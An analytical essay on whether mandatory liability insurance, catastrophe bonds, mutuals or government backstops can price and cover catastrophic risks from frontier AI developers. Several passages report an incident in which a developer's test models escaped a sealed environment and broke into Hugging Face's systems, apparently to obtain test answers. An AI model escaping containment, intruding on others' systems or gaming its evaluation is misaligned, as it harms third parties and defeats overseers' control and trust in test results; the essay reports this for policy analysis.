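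The tank study is evidence against part of the sceptics' argument about competition. Several private insurers were competing for Michigan's station owners, and they still charged more for dangerous tanks. An insurer that didn't would soon have lost money, because about 6% of facilities leaked each year before the change.

An insurer that charged far too little to cover rare catastrophes could take much longer to discover its mistake. If ten developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, we would expect one about every hundred years. The insurer would look profitable for most of that time, and the managers who set the price would probably have retired before the first claim.

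### What separated success from failure

For both fuel tanks and cars, the law required insurance, private insurers set the premiums, and many policyholders couldn't have paid for a serious accident themselves. The main difference was what the insurer could check. An inspector can confirm that a tank has double walls, and it will still have them after the inspection, but a driver can be careful one day and reckless the next.

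Being able to check how risky a tank is isn't enough to reduce harm unless the owner's premium or coverage depends on the result. State officials could have found out how each tank was built, but their funds charged every owner the same. They were also reluctant to refuse payment to owners who broke the technical rules, because the state wanted the leaks cleaned up. A private insurer could decline to renew those owners' policies.

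The Texas bonds worked for a different reason. They were large relative to what many small operators had to lose, so they changed which companies could afford to stay in business. In this respect, a small AI developer is more like a Texas operator than like Alphabet.

Suppose an AI start-up with $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $3 billion loss, and could halve that chance by spending $10 million a year. Without insurance, it would save only $5 million a year in expected losses, because it can't lose more than its assets, so it wouldn't spend the money. With $2 billion of cover and a premium that reflected its precautions, it would save another $10 million. Its total saving of $15 million would equal the benefit to society and exceed the cost of the precaution, so the start-up would take it.

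A developer with $100 billion would take this precaution without insurance, because it could pay the whole $3 billion itself. For a $1 trillion loss, a $2 billion policy would hardly change the developer's incentives, even if the insurer could see how careful the developer was. The case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends mostly on the inspections and minimum standards that an insurer might impose, and an insurer with only $2 billion at stake has limited reason to make these strict.

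## Whether insurers can price the risks of advanced AI

Insurers could charge Michigan's petrol stations according to risk because thousands of tanks had already leaked, but they have to set premiums for AI catastrophes before anyone has seen a loss of that kind.

### What goes into a premium

If an insurer offers a developer $200 million of cover for a year against a catastrophe caused by its models, the premium has four parts.

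- The expected loss is what the insurer would pay out on average. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of paying the full limit, this is $2 million.
- The charge for uncertainty allows for a mistaken estimate. If the true chance could be as high as 3%, the insurer might price the policy as if it were 2%, which adds another $2 million.
- The cost of capital rewards investors for the money the insurer keeps in reserve. If it sets aside the full $200 million and investors want 5% a year for putting that at risk, this part is $10 million.
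- Expenses, such as inspections and sales commission, might be $1 million.

The premium is $15 million, or 7.5% of the coverage limit, and only $2 million of that covers the insurer's best estimate of the claims it will pay.

An insurer spends much less on capital when it covers many unrelated risks. Suppose it sells 1,000 firms policies that each pay up to $200,000, and each firm has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer again expects to pay $2 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 19 in a year is less than 1 in 200, so $3.8 million will cover the claims in almost any year. Premiums supply about $2 million of that, so the insurer needs only about $1.8 million of capital, and its cost of capital falls from $10 million to about $90,000.

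Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same AI model, and that one fault in it would cause a loss at every firm. The expected loss could still be $2 million, but the insurer might have to pay the whole $200 million at once. It would need as much capital as it did for the single developer.

A large insurer could set aside less than the full limit, because an AI catastrophe and a bad hurricane season are unlikely to happen in the same year. Even so, the quoted prices are high. The table uses figures from Trout.

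| Policy | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for $100 million of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions (claims over faulty products or services) | 0.3% to 3% | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic AI | 6% to 10% | $6 million to $10 million |

The catastrophic AI figure comes from Trout's conversations with insurers, not from sales, and applies to policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell policies much larger than $500 million. A premium of 8% doesn't mean that insurers expect a catastrophe about every 12 years, since most of the premium may pay for capital and uncertainty.

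### Missing data, changing models and unsettled law

To estimate the expected loss, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three tests and had serious difficulty with five others. Two of the failures concerned the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI. CSIS names the third differently in different places.

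CSIS argues that nobody knows what a typical loss costs, citing a C$812 award against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice, a $25 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The range exaggerates the problem because these are very different kinds of loss. An insurer could probably price chatbot errors reasonably well after a few years of claims, but it can't learn the cost of a catastrophe that way.

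AI also changes faster than insurers can collect data. A policy usually lasts a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Claims from 2018 are therefore a poor guide to cyberattacks today.

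Liability law adds uncertainty, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The two companies had no contract covering such an incident. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. An insurer covering OpenAI would have had to guess whether a court would hold the company liable, and for how much.

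Correlated losses worry insurers most. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's mistake. The problem is worst for insurers that cover the many businesses using a model. An insurer that covers only the developer can cap its loss with a single policy limit, but that leaves most of a large loss uninsured.

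### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most businesses bought policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Aon arranges insurance, so it gains if clients decide they need clearer cover, but few in the industry seem to dispute that silent cover is common.

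Silent cover may compensate victims, but it does little to improve safety. An insurer that hasn't considered a risk charges nothing for it, so a business pays the same premium whether or not it uses AI carefully.

Insurers are gaining the option to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, and its first optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a business's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Two narrower versions remove part of that cover. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

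Insurers that adopt Verisk's forms, including AIG and Chubb, can choose whether to add these exclusions to their policies. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, and it has no current plans to use the exclusion, according to CSIS.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. But Bloomberg Law also says that insurers have made limited use of the exclusions so far, and it warns policyholders to worry more about older exclusions that happen to apply to AI claims. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover.

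Some insurers have written much broader exclusions than Verisk's. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover for a lawsuit just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in a letter to leading insurers in October. It called them a "backward step" that would cause more disputes, and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed them. Marsh acts for the businesses that buy insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want broad policies. Its objection is still reasonable for ordinary accidents. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, an insurer already knows roughly what such injuries cost, whether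 or not the robot used AI.

Several cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover AI, though often with a low limit. A business with $5 million of cyber cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell will sell from January 2027 to smaller businesses that use AI agents. In a 2026 report quoted by Hindustan Times, the think tank RAND calls the market "fragmented" and warns that it isn't keeping up with businesses' adoption of AI.

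### How much cover a frontier developer can buy

Developers have ordinary business insurance, but the limits are small compared with the claims they face. CSIS reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, 30 times the Munich Re limit.

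George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the specialist AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of liability cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo benefits if people think there is a large gap in the market, as does Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers up to $50 million.

Anthropic similarly says in its share-sale prospectus, published in October 2026, that its existing insurance may not be enough for claims over misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour, or their use in high-risk settings, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company adds that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, a passage that CBS News' *Anthropic's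 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also quotes.

The shortage is believable because insurers, brokers and a large buyer all describe it, even though their interests differ. The company's warning would be weak evidence on its own. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue.

Anthropic can also pay large bills itself. In 2025, Trout was unsure whether the company could pay a $20 billion bill. It now could, since it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to company figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. However, it has also promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

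A $50 million policy is less than 0.04% of those funds, so the money hardly matters to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that developers buy such policies partly to reassure investors and regulators, since an outsider has tested the system and accepted some of the risk. The test may be useful, but the insurer has too little at stake to have a strong reason to make it thorough.

### What cyber insurers asked and what they could check

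In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers will price AI risks badly because they have priced cybersecurity risks badly. Both are professors who have studied the cyber insurance market.

The cyber insurance market grew after 2002, when California passed a law that made companies report thefts of personal data. Customers who learned of a theft began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the cost. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand the market. Officials and companies hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, then offer discounts to businesses that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

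Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires to find out whether they encrypted their data, updated their software regularly, had a plan for responding to attacks, and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity. Some insurers refused to cover companies that lacked particular defences.

But an honest "yes" could still be misleading, because a company might encrypt its data badly, or require a second proof of identity for most accounts but miss some old ones. Finding such gaps in a large network takes a skilled team, which insurers usually didn't send. Most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same.

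Claims data didn't solve the problem either. Many companies never reported attacks, and attackers changed their methods when defences improved. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate claims too closely, because people suing their customers might obtain the findings. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, surprised insurers and led to large premium increases.

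Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI. Even the developers don't agree on how to make a model safe, so an insurer can't check for an accepted safety measure the way it can check a building for sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports directly.

Some evidence points the other way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible because multi-factor authentication is a single defence that an insurer can specify in a contract, but specifying one defence is very different from judging a company's security as a whole.

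CSIS accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but concludes instead that cyber insurers lacked shared incident data and outside inspectors to check customers' answers. It recommends creating both for AI insurance before that market grows. If CSIS is right, insurers would depend on an audit system that someone else built.

Larger premiums may make frontier developers easier to inspect than companies buying cyber insurance. A cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a premium of 0.5% of that limit brings in $25,000, which is too little to fund weeks of expert testing. The $200 million policy in the earlier example brings in $15 million, so the insurer could afford a specialist team for each developer, though the specialists might still disagree about what they found.

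### Trout's reply to the cyber comparison

Trout agrees that insurers will struggle to judge how safe a particular developer is, but points out that a government agency would struggle too. An insurer can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. For example, it could refuse to cover an AI product that lacks defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

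Trout also thinks that cyber insurers have priced their risks well overall. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, and a typical target is 40% to 60%. In 2017, the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks together caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance was 32.4%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because much of the loss from NotPetya fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Cyber insurers had also excluded many catastrophic losses or set low limits for them.

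The loss ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected computers, and notes that the ratio later returned to normal. But insurers had still failed to foresee a way in which one kind of disaster could cause another, and AI could produce many such surprises.

The loss ratio can't settle the dispute with Schwarcz and Wolff, as Trout acknowledges. An insurer can make a steady profit by charging every company in an industry the same rate, even if half of them are careless.

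### Nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorism

According to Trout, insurers do well with "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but can't measure precisely, and badly with "unknown unknowns", dangers they haven't imagined.

Nuclear power is the best example of insurers successfully pricing rare, serious accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has covered US reactors since the late 1950s, although it has few claims to learn from. Its engineers inspect each plant and add a surcharge if they find problems. Their ratings broadly agree with those of the government regulator and with a private safety index kept by the industry.

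A 1981 study used nuclear insurance premiums to estimate that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. By 1992, the accident record suggested that the insurers' estimate was closer.

The insurers may not have been good forecasters, though. The study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the accident could have influenced premiums. Premiums also include charges for capital and uncertainty, which make an insurer look more pessimistic than it is unless the calculation removes them. The pool has never risked much money either, and its maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation. Finally, a reactor stays much the same for decades, so an engineer who inspects it this year learns something about its risks next year.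 Inspecting a developer's models may not be as informative about their future risks.

Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. They had studied earlier epidemics and held capital for a year with many extra deaths. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income, however, had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts read the wording differently and made them pay.

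Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost them $32.5 billion, then the industry's most expensive event. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Trout's distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they hadn't imagined an attack as large as the one that year. Most insurers had heard of pandemics before 2020, but only some had worked out how one could lead to claims on their policies.

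Lawmakers have already named some possible AI catastrophes, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so an insurer could study each of these and charge something for covering it. Silent policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, are more worrying. They resemble commercial policies before 2001, which generally covered terrorism without charging for it. An AI catastrophe could lead to claims on thousands of policies whose insurers never considered that risk.

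### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

If insurers won't risk enough of their own money, a developer could look for investors who will. Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes an AI version of catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass some of the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes on to investors.

1. The developer sets up a separate legal company to issue the bond.
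2. Hedge funds and other professional investors buy it. The company keeps their money in safe assets.
3. Each year, the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, some or all of the money goes towards compensation and the investors lose it.
5. If nothing happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

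The money is set aside before the accident, so victims don't depend on an insurer being able to pay. But the contract must define precisely which catastrophes trigger payment. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. A court award would be accurate but might take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow quick payment but might miss a real disaster or trigger payment for a harmless incident. A threshold for total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's accident. A contract could also combine triggers, for instance by setting money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court has found the developer liable.

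The coupon would depend on this formula:

Coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

The expected loss is the share of their money investors expect to lose in an average year, and the risk multiple is the extra they want for taking the risk. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and, because AI is new, a multiple of 4 to 6. That gives a coupon of 10% to 14%, even higher than the premiums insurers quoted to Trout.

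They suggest that five developers might each pay $10 million a year. At those rates, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover for the group. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory.

An independent index, based on audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, would set each developer's surcharge, so safer developers would pay less. On $100 million of cover, a 10% coupon would cost $4 million a year less than a 14% coupon. Cedar, the large developer in the earlier example, makes more than that in half a day, so it wouldn't delay a launch to earn the discount.

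### Would the bond's price tell anyone about the risk?

Supporters hope the price would also show regulators how dangerous investors think AI is. The 2% expected loss doesn't show this, because Reti and Weil chose it to illustrate the calculation. Only a price that investors had agreed to pay would give regulators new information.

Even if the bond sold with a coupon of, say, 12%, a regulator would see only that figure and would have to guess how much of it reflected the risk multiple.

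| Risk multiple investors want | Expected loss the 12% coupon implies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% a year |
| 5 | 2% a year |
| 11 | 1% a year |

The multiple could be unusually high for AI. A hurricane doesn't usually bring down the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to crash. Investors would then lose money on the bond just when their other investments were falling. They would want a higher return for taking that risk, and a regulator could mistake the higher return for a sign of greater danger.

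Differences between developers' bonds would be more informative. If two bonds had the same trigger and size but Birch's traded at a much lower price than Ash's, investors would probably think Birch was more dangerous. This comparison requires a separate bond for each developer. It also depends on the bonds' trading prices if the index sets the coupon, because the coupon would then reflect only the auditors' opinion.

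Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also decline to buy because they didn't trust the trigger, or because a $350 million market was too small to justify hiring experts to study it.

Like insurers that underprice rare catastrophes, investors could also take decades to discover that they had misjudged the risk.

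The price of a catastrophe bond would be least informative about the worst outcomes. Investors can lose no more than the size of the bond, just as an insurer can lose no more than the policy limit, so the price reflects the chance that the bond is triggered but not the damage beyond that cap. The price would not reflect the risk of human extinction at all, because no investor could profit from having predicted it.

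## Designing an insurance requirement for a handful of developers

No policy or bond will cover the largest losses AI might cause, so a law that requires developers to insure has to set how much the insurer covers and who pays the rest. It also has to specify which developers must insure, against which harms, and with which insurers. These choices affect one another, because fewer insurers will sell a policy as the required limit rises.

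### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

Trout compares two possible mandates and strongly prefers the second.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and many businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
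| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
| Insurers | Any, including captives | Only insurers with a high financial strength rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for the new customers. With no past claims to learn from, they would mostly sell small policies and wait to see what went wrong. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Businesses would at least find out which AI losses their policies covered.

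The largest developers could avoid outside insurers by using a pure captive, an insurance company that is owned by the firm it insures and insures nobody else. Suppose Cedar, the largest of the three hypothetical developers, buys a $100 million policy from its own captive for $8 million a year. Both the premium and any insured loss stay within the group. Cedar has met the requirement without any outsider judging whether it is safe.

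Trout would bar pure captives and would not let developers comply just by holding enough assets. Shavell's theory favours requiring assets rather than insurance when an insurer can't see how careful a firm is, but Cedar already has plenty of its own money at stake. If the problem is Cedar's overconfidence or its race with rivals, only an outsider's judgement adds anything.

### Choosing the harms and the companies

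Trout's list of catastrophes includes critical infrastructure failures, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and failures that spread through widely used AI agents. A short list would make the insurer study those dangers instead of treating them as a small part of a general policy.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring insurance for the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for, and using other tools for anything larger. Weil argues that insurers would still reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the precautions against insurable and catastrophic harms overlap. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents all help prevent both.

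The argument fits OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face well, since a model that escapes from a test could do far more damage the next time. It fits biological weapons less well, because a model might cause no insured losses until someone used it to make one, and an insurer that watched only for ordinary claims would have no reason to look for that risk. Trout's approach of naming the catastrophe in the law seems better for that kind of harm.

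Annual policies could keep up with new models if they covered the developer as a whole. Weil suggests that the insurer reassess the developer when it starts a new frontier training run, publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or finds that a model has capabilities the insurer hadn't evaluated. The existing policy would still cover routine updates.

The same coverage limit would burden a smaller developer far more than a larger one. At a premium of 8%, a $2 billion policy costs $160 million a year. That is 0.3% of Cedar's $50 billion revenue but 16% of Ash's $1 billion. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with the scale of a developer's activities.

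Weil responds to complaints about cost by arguing that a developer that can't afford the premium for its practices should change them. This is reasonable if safer practices lower the premium. But most of an AI catastrophe premium may pay for the insurer's capital and its uncertainty, and Ash couldn't reduce either much by being careful.

### When no insurer will sell enough cover

Trout expects insurers to refuse policies much larger than $500 million, which would leave most of a $2 billion requirement uncovered.

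An insurer with only about ten customers can't spread the risk as it could across thousands of firms. An AI catastrophe could also produce claims on the insurer's other policies, so its total loss might be far above the $2 billion it had promised the developer.

If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, a shortage of insurers could shut down the industry. To avoid this, Trout proposes two ways to supply the missing cover.

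The first is a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and each has a 1% chance a year of a full claim. At an annual premium of 8% of cover, separate policies would cost them $800 million a year in total. If each instead puts $400 million into a mutual, the mutual has $2 billion in reserve.

- Expected claims are 1% of $2 billion for each developer, or $100 million in total.
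- If the reserve could have earned 5% a year more elsewhere, tying it up costs another $100 million.
- Leaving out expenses, each developer pays $40 million a year instead of $160 million.

One commercial insurer covering all five could pool the risks in the same way, but its owners would want a profit. A mutual can return any surplus to its members.

The weak point of this calculation is the single $2 billion reserve. If the five risks were independent, the chance of two or more claims in one year would be about 1 in 1,000. But frontier developers use similar methods, so one newly discovered way of attacking their models could cause accidents at several of them. The first claim would then use up the reserve, leaving nothing for the victims of the other accidents.

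Members of a mutual also have a reason to watch each other. If Cedar caused a $2 billion claim, the other four would lose $1.6 billion between them. Trout cites research finding that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors, and suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to their mutual.

Trout's second option is a joint underwriting association, a pool of insurers that regulators set up to cover a risk insurers otherwise refuse, requiring them to join if necessary. If 100 insurers shared one $2 billion policy equally, each would risk $20 million. Trout expects an association to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, and would use it mainly as a threat to make developers form the mutual. The threat would be hard to carry out quickly in the United States, because the states regulate insurance and an insurer can stop selling in a state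 whose rules it dislikes.

### The September 2026 proposal for a mutual

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer for frontier developers. They argue that courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to manage AI risk. Most lawsuits also end in a settlement between lawyers, so no expert investigates what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research.

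The reviews may be the most useful part. After the Hugging Face break-in, engineers from rival developers would have quickly understood how the model escaped, and their companies would have had a financial stake in the answer. A regulator might take months to hire people who could do the same work.

The same three people, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, had already made a historical case for mutuals in an opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which describes how Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. The comparison is only partly helpful, because brick walls were visible from the street, while developers would have to let their competitors' representatives inspect some of their most valuable secrets.

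Kvist and Dattani, like Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and share its commercial interest in AI insurance. A mutual may also struggle to attract members without a mandate, since a developer such as Anthropic could pay a $2 billion claim from its own cash. Trout concluded in an earlier paper that such a specialised insurer was unlikely to form by default.

### Nuclear power: insurance plus a bill for everyone

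Nuclear power is the closest precedent for requiring a dangerous industry to carry insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 for another 40 years, two layers of funding cover an accident at a large American reactor.

1. The operator must carry $500 million of liability cover for each site. It buys this from the pool American Nuclear Insurers.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator pays a retrospective premium, a charge collected after the accident. The maximum is about $166 million for each reactor it owns.

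With about 95 reactors, the second layer comes to roughly $15.8 billion, and the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that sum. Congress has promised to consider compensation above the cap but hasn't set any money aside.

Operators pay the retrospective premium in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. No accident has yet triggered the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the private insurers paid the claims and legal costs, which came to about $71 million.

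The pool's engineers rate each plant they inspect, and the rating affects its premium. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.3 million a year, or 0.26% of the limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted for catastrophic AI. If a poor rating raised that premium by 20%, the extra $260,000 would hardly matter to a plant that sells several hundred million dollars of electricity a year. Any effect the ratings have on safety probably comes less from premiums than from the inspections and the fact that a plant can't operate without cover.

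A nuclear plant operator also has a strong reason, apart from liability, to avoid accidents. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never produced electricity again, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. An AI developer, by contrast, might still be able to sell its model after the model had helped someone commit a terrible crime.

American nuclear operators have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout gives as a model for AI. It covers damage to the members' own plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity, but not harm to third parties. It shows that companies in a dangerous industry can run an insurer together, but because they were insuring their own losses, they had more reason to do so than AI developers would have to insure harm to third parties.

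The second layer would be harder to copy with so few companies. Ten AI developers would each have to promise about $1.6 billion to raise the same $15.8 billion. The largest could easily pay, but Ash couldn't, so each developer's share would have to depend on something like computing power or revenue.

### Space launch: the government sets the limit

A company that launches rockets from the United States must insure against harm to the public, but the required amount varies. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the maximum probable loss for each licence. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring. The company must insure for that amount, up to $500 million, or show that it can pay that much itself. If insurers won't sell that much cover at a reasonable cost, the company need only buy what is available.

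The federal government can pay up to roughly $4 billion, at today's prices, in claims above the required insurance if Congress approves the money. The launch company is responsible for anything beyond that.

| | Nuclear plant | Rocket launch |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | $500 million of private insurance | Private insurance for the FAA's estimate, up to $500 million |
| Second layer | About $15.8 billion from all reactor operators | Up to roughly $4 billion from the government |
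| Anything more | Congress decides | The launch company |

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss at $150 million and a rocket causes $1 billion of damage. The insurer pays $150 million, and the government can pay the other $850 million. The company has lost its rocket but pays none of the damages, so the government bears most of the risk without charging a premium.

The FAA can make its estimate because it knows how much a rocket weighs, how it might break up and how many people live under its path. The estimate still depends on debatable assumptions. For decades, the agency valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure that government auditors criticised as out of date.

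Nobody can calculate a 1-in-10-million loss for an AI model in this way. But an agency, rather than the insurer or the company, could still decide how much cover each developer needs, and raise the amount when a new model turned out to be more dangerous. The agency would have to judge the amount from tests of the model's capabilities and how widely the developer planned to release it.

### Who pays above the limit

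The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil, who thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Sixteen trillion dollars is 8,000 times the $2 billion limit in Trout's narrow mandate.

#### Rivals

The legal scholar Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared residual liability for AI in 2025. If a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers have to pay part of the remainder, an arrangement that resembles the second layer of nuclear cover. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that this would provide more money for victims and give companies a reason to monitor one another. The developers might then insure each other through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do even though they compete for clients.

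In the earlier $1 trillion example, a $200 million precaution would save the developer only $50 million a year in expected losses. If four rivals with $100 billion each also had to pay, each of them would save another $50 million a year when the first developer took more care. The total saving would be $250 million a year, which would make the precaution worth paying for.

But the first developer's own saving is still only $50 million, so the other four need a way to make it act, such as charging it more or threatening to expel it from a mutual that the law requires it to join. Without that power, shared liability would mostly expose careful companies to the mistakes of careless ones. It could also bankrupt the whole industry at once, including the companies best placed to help respond to the disaster.

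#### Taxpayers

The government could cover some of the losses instead. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have also called for a federal backstop.

The usual model is the programme Congress created in 2002, after insurers stopped covering terrorism. Each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of its premiums from the previous year, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The programme covers up to $100 billion of losses a year across the industry.

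The insurer has some reason to price the risk properly because it bears a share of the losses, but the government charges nothing in advance for its own share. If the government did the same for AI, developers would get free cover for the worst losses. It could charge a premium, but it would then face the same pricing problem as private insurers.

Each year, as part of the terrorism programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses, as AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains. A similar exercise for AI would be useful even without a backstop, because it could show insurers how much they would owe under policies that don't mention AI.

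#### The developer, before the catastrophe

Weil's third idea covers near misses, in which a developer's carelessness causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that was avoided.

For example, suppose a careless way of testing models has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and a 10% chance of causing a near miss. The expected catastrophic loss is $1 billion. The developer has only $100 billion to lose, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it ignores the other $900 million. If the court awarded $9 billion after each near miss, the developer would expect to pay that $900 million.

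This works while the developer still has the money. Many American states also forbid companies from insuring against punitive damages, so the developer couldn't pass the cost to an insurer.

But a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred. The award could also be hard to defend on appeal. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and if the near miss had caused $50 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 180 times that amount. Courts can consider potential harm, but probably not to that extent without a new law. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so this approach depends on effective incident reporting.

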